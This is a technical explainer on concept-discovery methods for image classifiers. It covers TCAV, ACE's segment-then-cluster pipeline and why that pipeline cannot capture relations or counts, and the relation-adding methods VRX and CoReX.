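# Concept discovery by segmenting and clustering images, and the concepts it cannot find

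## What does it mean to explain an image classifier by concepts?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Their millions of internal numbers come from training rather than from rules written by a programmer, so people can't simply read those numbers to find out why a photograph got its score. Concept-based explanation is one response to this problem. In this literature, a concept is a property, such as "striped" or "wheel", that people can recognise across many images and that may affect the classifier's output. A concept-based explanation might include the fact that stripes raise the zebra score, and the share of zebra photographs in which they do.

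Some methods need a person to supply the concepts, and others search for them. The best-known search method, Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE, 2019), cuts images into connected regions and groups those that the network represents similarly. Other search methods factorize the matrix of the network's activations. A search can only find concepts that its building blocks can represent, and connected regions seem poorly suited to representing some of the things people notice in pictures.

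### From pixels to feature maps

Research on concept discovery began with convolutional networks. A photograph enters such a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a small filter, often 3 pixels by 3, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. Each of the layer's many filters produces its own grid of these sums, called a channel. The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of channels in the same way. Early layers mostly detect edges, while later layers detect more complicated shapes and parts of objects.

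A layer's output for one image is called a feature map. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes it as a cube, with two dimensions for the position in the image and the third for the channel. The values of all the channels at one position form a position vector, which describes what the network detected around that spot. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, a widely used network, turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into a feature map of 7 × 7 positions, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers.

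How much of the image counts as "around that spot"? The part that can influence a position vector is its receptive field, and its width follows from a short recurrence that *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives:

r(l−1) = s(l) · r(l) + k(l) − s(l)

Here k(l) is the width of layer l's filter and s(l) is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. The calculation starts with r = 1 at the layer of interest and works back to the pixels. Three layers of 3-wide filters with stride 1 give receptive fields of 3, then 5, then 7 pixels. If the first of the three layers has stride 2, the final result is 11. Strides multiply, so the receptive field grows fast in deep networks. For a network that reconstructs medical images, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) gives a receptive field 49 pixels wide at the shallowest setting, 331 at the third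 and over 640 at the fourth, where every pixel can affect every other.

These widths are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly as a bell curve, so the pixels with a real effect fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. A position vector from a late layer may therefore depend mostly on its own neighbourhood, even if its theoretical field covers the whole photograph.

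A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into a fixed grid of squares, often 16 pixels wide, and converts each square into a vector called a patch token. An image 224 pixels on a side gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors, with weights that the network computes afresh for each image. Information can therefore cross the whole image in the first layer, while a convolutional network needs many layers. The tokens still form a grid, so each position still has its own vector, but the receptive field of that vector is the entire image almost from the start. The network also receives all the squares together, unlike when a discovery method cuts a patch out of a photograph and feeds it to the network without its surroundings.

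### From "where" to "what"

Before concept-based explanations, the usual way to explain a classifier's decision was a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the photograph that marks how much each region contributed to the score. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are two common ways of computing one, and according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), heatmaps are still the most prevalent way of presenting regional importance. But if the overlay glows on a zebra's flank, the cause could be the stripes, the contrast of black and white, or the outline of the belly, and the glow would look the same in each case. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe this as the difference between "where" the model focused and "what" it focused on, and note that the problem remains even when the heatmap is faithful to the model. It arises because, as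 *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out, a heatmap sums over all the channels at each position in the feature map, so it doesn't show which detectors were responsible.

There is also evidence that people who see where a heatmap highlights an image can still misjudge what the network relied on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how often the caption was wrong. They tested each network on images without captions to learn whether it relied on the picture or the caption. They then showed 50 online workers heatmaps from two of the networks and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very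 confident about as often when wrong as when right. The researchers' own concept scores closely matched the results of the test without captions. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the researchers did not ask the workers to interpret concept scores, and the experiment covered only two heatmap methods.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues proposed the concept activation vector, or CAV. A layer's output is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in an activation space with one axis per number. An analyst gathers images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, along with a set of random images, and runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points with a flat boundary. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to that boundary,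 pointing toward the concept images.

The next step is to see how the class score responds to a small move in that direction. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, h for the rest of the network up to the score of the class, and v for the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class to the concept on that image is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

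where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and the CAV for "striped" were (0.6, 0.8). Five zebra photographs might then give:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | S(x) | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
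| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | yes |
| C | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 | yes |
| D | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | no |
| E | (3, 0) | 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 | yes |

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Moving photograph A's activations by 0.1 along the CAV would raise its zebra score by about 0.2.

Photograph B counts as much as photograph A, though its sensitivity is a tenth of the size, and a slightly different CAV could push B below zero and lower the score to 0.6. This is a real weakness, because the CAV depends on which random images the analyst drew. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5, the neutral value, in the next. More random images make the CAV steadier, with its variance shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to their number, but the score can still vary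 widely when sensitivities are near zero. Kim and colleagues guarded against meaningless CAVs by repeating the training, typically 500 times, and keeping only concepts whose scores differed significantly from 0.5. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, suggest replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half.

Schnoor and colleagues also distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses that concept for a given class. The linear classifier's accuracy at telling concept images from random ones measures the first, and the TCAV score measures the second. A layer can encode fog well even if the network's zebra score doesn't depend on it.

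The label on a CAV can also be unreliable. Nicolson and colleagues show that a vector trained on "striped" may also encode "red", and that vectors for the same concept in two layers may affect the output differently. A CAV can also encode position, such as "striped, on the right-hand side", because Kim and colleagues flatten the whole feature map into one long vector before training, so each position keeps its own weights (for the ResNet-50 map above, 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 of them). Correlated concepts can make TCAV scores misleading too. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe a test in which vertical lines were always red and horizontal lines always green. The TCAV score for colour is high in this test even if the model has learned only the direction of the lines.

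### Who supplies the concepts?

Someone has to choose each concept and collect examples of it. This is manageable for a single concept. Kim and colleagues got usable CAVs from 30 pictures per concept, collected with an image search engine, and Wenkmann and Garreau put the average in Broden, a widely used labelled collection, at about 50. The work adds up when there are hundreds of concepts or when only a specialist can label the images.

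The harder problem is choosing which concepts to test. Kim and colleagues found that a network's "dumbbell" score depended on arms, presumably because people in the photographs were holding the dumbbells. They had reason to test for arms because an earlier technique for visualising networks had produced pictures of dumbbells with an arm attached. Without that hint, an analyst might never have thought to do so. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ACE, objects to hand-labelled concepts mainly on these grounds. There are endless possible concepts, people choose among them according to their own expectations, and a method that can test only what someone has already labelled will discover very little. Automatic discovery was meant to spare the analyst both the choosing and the labelling, though a person would still look at the resulting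 groups of examples and name them.

When ACE automated the search for examples, it restricted them to connected regions of an image, which CAVs do not require. A program that finds its own examples needs a rule for what counts as one, and ACE uses segments, the connected regions produced by a segmentation algorithm. An analyst who supplies examples by hand can use whole photographs, such as twenty foggy streets, and nothing in the definition of a CAV requires the fog to have an outline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also allows a concept to be "implicitly globally encoded into the whole image". A CAV still fails when no flat boundary can separate a concept's examples from the rest, but that is a limit on the shape of the boundary, not on where in the image the evidence lies.

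### Concepts that do not lie in one place

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) takes its list of visual concepts from earlier work. The list covers scenes, whole objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, but not relations between objects or the number of objects. For most of the listed concepts, the evidence lies in a single connected region of the image. A concept is non-contiguous when its evidence is not confined to one such region. This can happen in at least four ways, which require different things from a discovery method.

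The evidence for a concept may be scattered across an image. In a photo of a kitchen floor where a dog has left muddy prints, each print is a small region surrounded by clean tiles, while the concept "tracked-in mud" covers the whole trail.

A concept may lie in how regions of an image are placed relative to each other. A cup of coffee standing on a laptop is different from a cup standing beside one, but cutting out the cup and the laptop would give much the same two pieces from both photographs.

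Number is another case. The candles on a seven-year-old's cake look just like the candles on a five-year-old's, and no single candle shows how many there are.

A concept can also be a property of the whole image, which makes it a scene-level concept. In a photograph of a foggy street, the nearest lamp post has crisp edges, the next is paler, and the far end of the road is not visible. This fading with distance across the whole frame identifies the fog, and a grey rectangle cut from the middle of the photograph could just as well be overcast sky or a painted wall.

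Real concepts often combine these. A crowded railway platform involves many people, standing close together, across most of the picture, and a method might detect one of those properties and miss the others.

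## How does segment-then-cluster discovery work, step by step?

ACE explains one class at a time. An analyst supplies a trained classifier and some photographs of the class, and ACE returns groups of image pieces, each group with an importance score. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted each piece to mean something to a person on its own, the pieces in a group to look alike, and the scores to show which groups the prediction depends on. A person could cut out the meaningful regions and sort them by hand. ACE automates both steps, then computes a TCAV score for each group.

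Ghorbani and colleagues tried the method on Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked 100 classes at random and drew 50 training photographs from each. Fifty were enough, possibly because the concepts appear in so many photographs of a class.

### Cutting up the photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues segmented images with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). SLIC groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into small segments called superpixels, without any knowledge of what the picture shows. The researchers decided against programs that assign every pixel to a named category, such as road or sky, because the best ones are neural networks, which need more computing, and most can't segment the same picture at several levels of detail.

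Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, describe each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. To cut an image of N pixels into about k superpixels, SLIC first places k centres on a regular grid, at a spacing of S = √(N/k). It shifts each centre slightly to the spot nearby where the colour changes least, so that no centre starts on an edge. It then assigns each pixel to the centre with the smallest distance D:

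D = √( d_c² + (d_s / S)² · m² )

Here d_c is the difference in colour between the pixel and the centre, d_s is the distance between them in the image, and m sets how much position counts relative to colour. Once every pixel has a centre, SLIC moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment. Ten rounds are enough for most images.

Suppose a photograph is 300 pixels square and k is 50, so S is about 42. One pixel is 34 pixels from centre A and differs from it in colour by 6. It is 17 pixels from centre B and differs from it in colour by 12. With the default m of 10, D is about 10 for A and 12.7 for B, so the pixel goes to A, which is further away but closer in colour. If m is 40, the top of the range Achanta and colleagues give, the distances are about 33 and 20, so the pixel goes to B. Raising m makes the superpixels more compact and regular, but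 they follow the edges in the picture less closely.

SLIC doesn't compare every pixel with every centre. It searches only a square window, 2S wide, around each centre. This is the main reason for its speed, but it also limits how far a superpixel can spread. ACE runs SLIC three times on each photograph, with k set to 15, 50 and 80, to catch whole objects, parts of objects and textures. For the 300-pixel photograph, the three runs work out as follows:

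| Segments requested | Grid spacing S | Width of search window | Average share of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 77 pixels | 155 pixels | 6.7% |
| 50 | 42 pixels | 85 pixels | 2.0% |
| 80 | 34 pixels | 67 pixels | 1.25% |

The distance formula does not guarantee that a superpixel is in one piece. A pixel can match a centre in colour and lie inside its window, yet be surrounded by another superpixel. Achanta and colleagues call such pixels "orphaned", and SLIC ends by reassigning them to a nearby superpixel so that every segment is a single connected region.

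Because the connectivity step makes each segment a single connected region, two muddy prints on the kitchen floor can't share a segment unless it also includes the clean tile between them. The fog in a street scene can't be a segment, because even at the coarsest setting the search window spans only about half the width of the picture.

Segments can also cross the outlines of objects. Achanta and colleagues compared SLIC's boundaries with edges that people had drawn on 300 photographs. At about 500 superpixels per image, 82% of the hand-drawn edges lay within two pixels of a superpixel boundary. ACE's highest setting is 80 segments, so its segments are much larger and more likely to cross an object's outline. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that some segments will be meaningless or will mix several objects and textures, and count on the later steps to remove them.

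### Passing each segment through the network

The three runs request 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 for the 50 photographs of a class, though SLIC produces only roughly the number requested. Each run covers the whole photograph, so the 145 segments cover it three times, and the average segment takes up about 2% of it.

*Visual Concept Connectome* (2024) compares ACE's segments with those of its own method, and its measurements fit this estimate. Across four networks, ACE's segments took up between 1.0% and 2.8% of the image and did not grow consistently from early layers to late ones. In ResNet-50, the receptive field grew from 43 pixels to 435 over the same layers. So a late layer, whose position vectors can draw on the whole image, gets segments about as small as an early layer does.

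ACE passes each segment through the network without the rest of the photograph. The network accepts only images of a fixed size, and Ghorbani and colleagues give two different descriptions of how they convert segments to that size. In the main text, they resize each segment without preserving its proportions. In the appendix, they pad it with grey at a value of 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero.

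ACE fills each segment out to a rectangle with grey, then stretches the rectangle to the full input size, so the segment's original position and size are lost. Padding alone could leave a strip of sky at the top of an otherwise grey frame, and the feature map would encode its position. With resizing, the strip fills the frame. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (Jain, 2023), which reuses the ACE pipeline, accordingly describes each concept as "a cluster of rescaled patches".

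Resizing segments can help ACE group similar objects of different sizes. Ghorbani and colleagues report that it put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice as big as the other. They also warn that the procedure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportion. Stretching a segment can also change how its texture looks.

The network's output for each patch comes from a late layer called mixed_8. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and chose this one as a compromise, since earlier layers are better for comparing textures and colours and later ones are better for comparing objects.

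The released code may discard still more information about position. Snyk's *How to use the tcav.utils function in tcav*, a page of code examples, shows part of the script that runs ACE. The script sets an option named "channel_mean" to true. The name suggests that the program averages each channel over all positions in the feature map, which would leave one number per channel. A patch with a wheel on the left and a headlight on the right would then have much the same description as its mirror image. Some later accounts of ACE say it flattens the map into one long vector instead, which would preserve the layout inside the patch but still not the patch's place in the photograph.

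### Sorting the segments and discarding most of them

Each of the 7,250 segments is now a point in activation space. ACE groups these points with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. SLIC adapts the same procedure for pixels, but its distance measure includes position in the image. This second round of clustering uses only the activations, so segments from different photographs, or from opposite corners of the same one, can end up in the same cluster.

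Straight-line distance between activations is a sensible measure of similarity only if patches that look alike to people have activations that are close together. Ghorbani and colleagues rely on earlier work that found this in the late layers of networks trained on ImageNet. They still say that the success of ACE depends "above all" on using a network to measure similarity.

ACE uses k-means with K set to 25, a choice made after trying two other clustering methods. One of these, affinity propagation, tended to produce 30 to 70 clusters, which then needed a second round of merging. With K at 25, the average cluster holds 290 segments. K-means assigns every segment to the nearest cluster, even a meaningless scrap of background that matches it poorly. ACE therefore keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre, which leaves at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 segments, or 14% of the original 7,250.

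Next, ACE removes whole clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues announce three types of cluster to remove but describe only two: those whose segments come from one or a few photographs, and those with very few segments. They then list three types to keep. With 50 photographs, the conditions for keeping a cluster are:

| Type of cluster | Photographs it draws on | Segments it contains |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | more than 25 | any number |
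| Medium frequency and medium popularity | at least 13 | more than 50 |
| High popularity | any number | more than 100 |

A cluster that ACE has cut to 40 segments could never meet the second or third condition, so the program presumably counts the segments before the cut. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) supports this reading, since it keeps clusters of more than 50 segments and credits the rule to ACE.

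These rules are meant to separate what is typical of a class from what happens to appear in a few pictures. Nearly every photograph of a police van includes asphalt, so asphalt should form a cluster that the rules keep. They should discard grass if only one van stands on it.

But the rules also remove some concepts that could matter. Suppose a distinctive badge appears in 12 of the 50 photographs and accounts for three segments in each. Its cluster would have 36 segments and fail all three conditions, even if the network relied heavily on the badge whenever it was there. ACE would discard the cluster before computing any TCAV score. The third condition can also keep a cluster that represents too few photographs, because it sets no minimum number of them. A single picture yields 145 segments, so a close-up almost entirely of grass could in principle supply more than 100 similar segments and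 pass.

Users can change many of these settings. The instructions for the released code (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019, *ACE*) give an example run with a different network (GoogLeNet) and layer (mixed4c) from those in the paper. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer*, an interactive tool based on ACE for people without expertise in machine learning. They kept the 50 photographs and the three segment counts, but used GoogLeNet and only 10 clusters per class. They extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 classes, or about 8.5 per class. Using 25 clusters could have divided the same photographs more finely, so the number of concepts that ACE finds depends partly on this setting and not only on the network.

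### Ranking what is left

ACE then computes a TCAV score for each surviving cluster, using its patches as the concept examples, and repeats the calculation with many sets of random images. Ghorbani and colleagues recommend more than 20 sets and use 40 in their example run.

This step may not isolate the concept. According to the instructions, the comparison sets are folders of randomly selected ImageNet images, while the concept examples are magnified patches, often with grey around them. If the program uses the random images whole, the linear classifier could separate the two sets partly by the grey or the magnification, and the CAV would then encode some of those differences along with the concept. The class photographs used for the TCAV score are whole images, so ACE also applies a direction learned from isolated patches to complete scenes.

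The resulting rankings are often easy to understand. For police vans, the lettering and the tyres scored high and the asphalt did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs and found jerseys in 48 of them, so the network had apparently picked up a real regularity in its data. In the carousel class, the lights mattered more than the seats. (They also tested the ranking by adding and removing concepts, and by stitching patches onto blank images.)

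ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network distinguishes them or the clustering had split one concept into three. They also found some incoherent clusters, but never among the five most important concepts of any of the 100 classes.

Jain's experiments suggest how much ACE depends on this last step. Jain used ACE's segmentation and clustering to produce concept labels for training a new model. The model didn't exist yet, so Jain couldn't compute TCAV scores, and every cluster counted equally.

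This worked well when the model had to add two handwritten digits placed side by side. The new model was right 94.7% of the time, against 92.8% for an ordinary network of similar design. On photographs of birds, it did worse than the ordinary network. Jain suspects that many of the clusters captured forest and sea instead of the birds, and one of the concepts found for an albatross was water. Jain did not test this explanation, but it fits how the method works. A handwritten digit on a blank background is close to an ideal segment, but most of the segments in a photograph of a seabird may well be sea.

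### Testing the groups on people

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the groups made sense to 30 participants. In the first test, participants had to pick the intruder out of six images, five of which came from the same concept. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions that used ACE's concepts and 15 that used hand-labelled concepts from the Broden collection, in random order. They were right on 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled ones, where guessing would give 17%.

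This is good evidence that the groups are coherent, but it doesn't show that they are better than hand-labelled ones. The scores differ by 0.3 of a question per person, and both are so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have shown a larger difference. ACE also keeps only the segments nearest each cluster's centre, which favours examples that look alike.

In the second test, participants saw two sets of four segments, one from a single ACE concept and the other drawn at random from photographs of the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. Over 15 questions, they picked the ACE concept 95.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This was an easy comparison, though, because four unrelated segments rarely suggest anything in particular.

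Participants then described their chosen set in one word, and they agreed much less on this. On average, 56% used the most common word for a set or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common. For one set, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". On average, two participants gave the same answer to only 5.8 of the 15 questions.

Ghorbani and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the concepts have consistent meanings, and the agreement among free one-word answers is well above chance. But "person" and "face" are different explanations of a prediction. If the network responds to faces, it may fail on someone who has turned away, and we can't tell which of the two it has learned from a group of patches that all show faces.

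These tests cover only groups that ACE returned, so they could not have detected a missing concept. They also provide little evidence about whether the groups capture what the network uses. *FACE* (2025) tested this on ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with 10,000 ImageNet images, by measuring how the network's predictions change as concepts are added or removed. ACE did substantially worse than the paper's own method and two older ones, all based on matrix factorization. People can therefore find a group of patches clear and coherent even when it accounts poorly for the network's behaviour.

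### Where its inventors saw the limits

Ghorbani and colleagues say their results apply only to concepts present as "groups of pixels", and they expect more complex and abstract concepts to be difficult to extract automatically. They chose images partly because grouping features into meaningful units is simple there. They also suggest adjusting the segmentation to each class, since a nature scene may contain fewer concepts than a city scene.

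The restriction is tighter than this wording suggests, because SLIC's final step allows only connected groups of pixels. The muddy prints on a kitchen floor aren't connected, so they can't form one segment. Clustering can partly make up for this by grouping the prints together, but it keeps them as separate prints and doesn't record which ones came from the same floor or how they were arranged.

One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, raised its connection to dictionary learning. Dictionary learning describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned set, whereas k-means assigns it to a single cluster. The researchers replied that this was a very interesting direction, and that applying more sophisticated methods of this kind to the network's activations could reduce the need for segmentation and learn more complex concepts.

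## Why can a collection of patches not carry relations or counts?

By the time ACE clusters the segments, it has replaced each one with the vector that the network gives to a single resized patch. The vector describes what the patch looks like, but it leaves out several other facts about the segment:

| Missing fact | Step that removes it | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the photograph | Stretching the patch to the full input size | Whether a cup stands on a laptop or beside it |
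| Size | The same stretching | Whether a car is close or far away |
| Surroundings | Filling the rest of the patch with grey | Whether a grey area is fog, sky or a painted wall |
| Source photograph | Clustering by activations alone | Whether two muddy prints lie on the same floor |
| Number of similar segments in the photograph | Pooling the segments of all 50 photographs | Whether a cake has five candles or seven |

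ACE keeps track of which photograph each segment came from, and it could easily save each segment's coordinates too. But the clustering doesn't use any of this information, so it can't become part of a concept.

### Two pictures with the same pieces

If a white picture has a red square near the left edge and a blue square equally near the right edge, its mirror image has the blue square on the left. If the segmentation is clean, each square is one segment and the background is another. Each square then gives the same patch in both pictures. The background does too, because it is a white sheet with two square holes, which looks the same in a mirror.

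Write e(s) for the vector of segment s on its own, and B(x) for the collection of vectors from picture x, with repeats allowed but no order:

B(x) = {e(s₁), e(s₂), …, e(sₙ)}

If B(x) = B(y), no clustering of the segments can distinguish x from y. K-means receives the same points whichever picture is in the set, so from the same starting centres it finds the same clusters. It assigns each segment using only its vector, so both pictures get the same concepts. A larger K or a different clustering method wouldn't help, because the input would still be identical.

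Suppose a classifier puts the two pictures in different classes without error. ACE would return red squares, blue squares and white background for both classes. The TCAV scores could still differ, because ACE computes them from whole pictures of each class. An analyst might learn that red patches raise one class score and lower the other, but not that the order of the squares is the reason.

The argument is weaker for counts. A photograph of three identical coins on a plain cloth gives three copies of the coin vector, and a photograph of five gives five, so the two collections differ. But they contain the same kinds of segment, and ACE reports only the kinds. If each coin is one segment, 50 photographs of three coins supply 150 coin segments, and 50 photographs of five coins supply 250. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the cluster's centre in both cases and returns the same coin concept.

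Both examples assume clean segmentation. In practice, SLIC may cut the red square slightly differently in the two pictures. The collections would then differ, but not in a way that reliably depends on the order of the squares. The background can also carry some information about the number of coins. If the cloth were a single segment, it would have three holes in one photograph and five in the other, and the network could respond to the difference. SLIC's limited search window makes a segment that large unlikely, but a smaller piece of cloth might still include the outlines of two or three coins.

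The other assumption is that the patch doesn't keep its position. Padding the patch without stretching it would keep its position, but each vector would still describe only where one square is in the frame, not where it is relative to the other. For example, a red square in the middle of the picture could be on either side of a blue one.

Some classifiers may depend little on how the parts of an image are arranged. Ghorbani and colleagues tested Inception-V3 on images made by placing examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background, with 100 images per class. The network classified more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. The network can evidently recognise many of these images without the usual arrangement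 of parts. The images lacked the rest of the photograph as well as the original arrangement, so either loss could explain the lower accuracy on the remaining classes.

### What can survive inside a segment

A single segment can preserve a relation if it contains everything the relation involves. The word "Police" on the side of a van is an arrangement of letters, and ACE can return it as a concept because the letters are close together. A face segment also keeps the eyes above the mouth. The network processes the whole segment at once, so the segment's vector can encode how the parts are arranged.

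A single segment is most likely to contain related parts when they belong to one compact object. SLIC tends to put a red square and a blue square in separate segments even when they touch, because their colours differ. The coarsest setting is more likely to combine them, but even its segments are too small to hold a cup and a laptop at opposite ends of a desk.

### Why a tally of segments does not count objects

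Since the coin vectors repeat, it seems possible to recover the count by tallying the coin segments in each photograph, but only if this is done before ACE cuts the clusters down and each coin has exactly one segment. After the cut, 40 segments spread over 50 photographs come to less than one per photograph. ACE also segments every photograph three times, so one coin can produce several segments.

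Suppose two photographs are each 300 pixels square. One shows three coins that are 80 pixels wide, and the other shows five coins that are 50 pixels wide. If all the segments in a run are about the same size, the number that cover coins depends on the share of the picture that the coins take up:

| | Three large coins | Five small coins |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture | 16.8% | 10.9% |
| Coin segments in the run of 15 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
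| Coin segments in the run of 50 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| Coin segments in the run of 80 | 13.4 | 8.7 |
| Total | 24.3 | 15.8 |

The photograph with fewer coins gets the higher tally because the tally measures area. A large coin produces roughly one segment in the first run, three in the second and four or five in the third. Using only one run doesn't fix this, since no single setting suits both sizes of coin.

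A program could instead join neighbouring coin segments into blobs and count the blobs, which would work as long as no two coins touch. But the program would be doing the counting, so the result wouldn't show whether the classifier's output depends on the number of coins.

### Adding relations afterwards

*A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps the patches and uses a second model to add back the relations between them. Its method, VRX (visual reasoning explanation), turns ACE's concepts into the nodes of a graph.

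VRX first uses Grad-CAM heatmaps to restrict the search to the foreground. Ge and colleagues added this step because ACE, given 50 ambulance photographs, mostly found pieces of background. VRX then runs ACE's procedure and stores the average vector of each of the top concepts, four per class in their examples. It segments each new photograph and looks for patches whose vectors are close to these averages. (The paper requires a distance "larger than a threshold", which must be a slip. *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which builds on VRX, requires a distance below the threshold.) If VRX doesn't find a concept, it fills that concept's node with a small constant.

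Every node has an edge to every other node, in both directions. The edge from concept j to concept i starts out with four numbers, the coordinates of the two patches, and has a learned weight e for how much i depends on j. The weights differ between classes, so each photograph gets a separate graph for every class under consideration. A graph network then updates the vector f of each concept in three rounds:

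new fᵢ = W₁fᵢ + Σⱼ W₃[eⱼᵢW₂fⱼ, pⱼᵢ]

Here pⱼᵢ holds the location numbers on the edge, the square brackets join two lists end to end, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices. Each concept therefore receives a message from every other concept, along with information about where the two are. After the last round, each concept has 32 numbers and each edge has 5. Four concepts and 12 edges give 4 × 32 + 12 × 5 = 188 numbers per class, which a small final network turns into class scores.

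Ge and colleagues train the graph network to give the same scores as the original classifier, not the correct labels. During training they randomly hide one of the concepts detected in the photograph, so the graph network must also match the classifier's response to a missing part. VRX can then calculate how much each node and edge contributed to a score. In one example, the parts of a school bus and their positions all counted in favour of "school bus", and nearly all counted against "fire engine".

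The graph restores positions but not counts, because it has only one node per concept. A lorry with ten wheels gets a single wheel node, just as a car does.

Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, took a different route with CoReX, which doesn't use segments. It treats each filter in the network's last convolutional layer as a possible concept and traces the class score back to it. If unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j with weight wᵢⱼ, the relevance R passes backward according to

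Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where k runs over all the units that feed j. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. By setting the other filters to zero and continuing back to the pixels, CoReX finds the region of the image where one filter mattered.

It then draws a polygon around each region and computes how the polygons relate, such as which is to the right of another, whether they overlap and how far apart they are. Aleph, a program that searches for logical rules, receives these facts for images that the network assigned to the class and for images that it assigned to a similar class. It looks for rules that fit only the first group. One rule for telling teapots from vases was that the spout is to the right of the handle, which holds for teapots that face right.

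The rules gave the same answer as the network on 98.6% to 100% of images, across faces, teapots and vases, and tissue samples. However, Finzel and colleagues appear to have measured this agreement on the same images they used to learn each set of rules. Aleph can also store an image that no rule covers as a special case, which would raise the agreement without explaining anything.

Finzel and colleagues also showed explanations of bird classifications to four people with experience in ornithology or birding. They preferred heatmaps combined with rules to either alone. Their rankings agreed moderately for sparrows (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but barely for blackbirds (0.18). The study measured how useful the explanations seemed, so it can't show that the network uses the relations in them.

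### Do the relations belong to the classifier?

In both methods, the coordinates come from the image, and the added model determines how they are used. Such a model can match a classifier's outputs without working the same way. For example, a fire engine's wheels are always near the bottom in ordinary photographs, so a classifier that detects only the presence of wheels might still agree with a graph network that also uses their position. To find out whether the original classifier uses position, one has to move the wheels and see whether its output changes.

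Ge and colleagues moved the wheels of a fire engine into the sky, and the scores on the edges between the wheels and the other concepts fell, as they should. But those scores come from the graph network. They would be evidence about Xception, the classifier under study, only if Xception's own fire-engine score also fell because of the wheels' position.

Their largest test did use Xception's own output. They took 119 images it had misclassified, used VRX to find the parts that counted against the correct class, and replaced those parts with better examples from other images. Xception then misclassified only 5 of the images, compared with 117 when they pasted in random patches instead and 115 when they replaced parts that were already good. So VRX is good at finding the parts that mislead Xception. The evidence for its edges is weaker, because swapping one wheel for another changes how the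 wheel looks, not where it is. VRX attributed only 6 of the 119 errors to structure alone and 108 to concepts and structure together.

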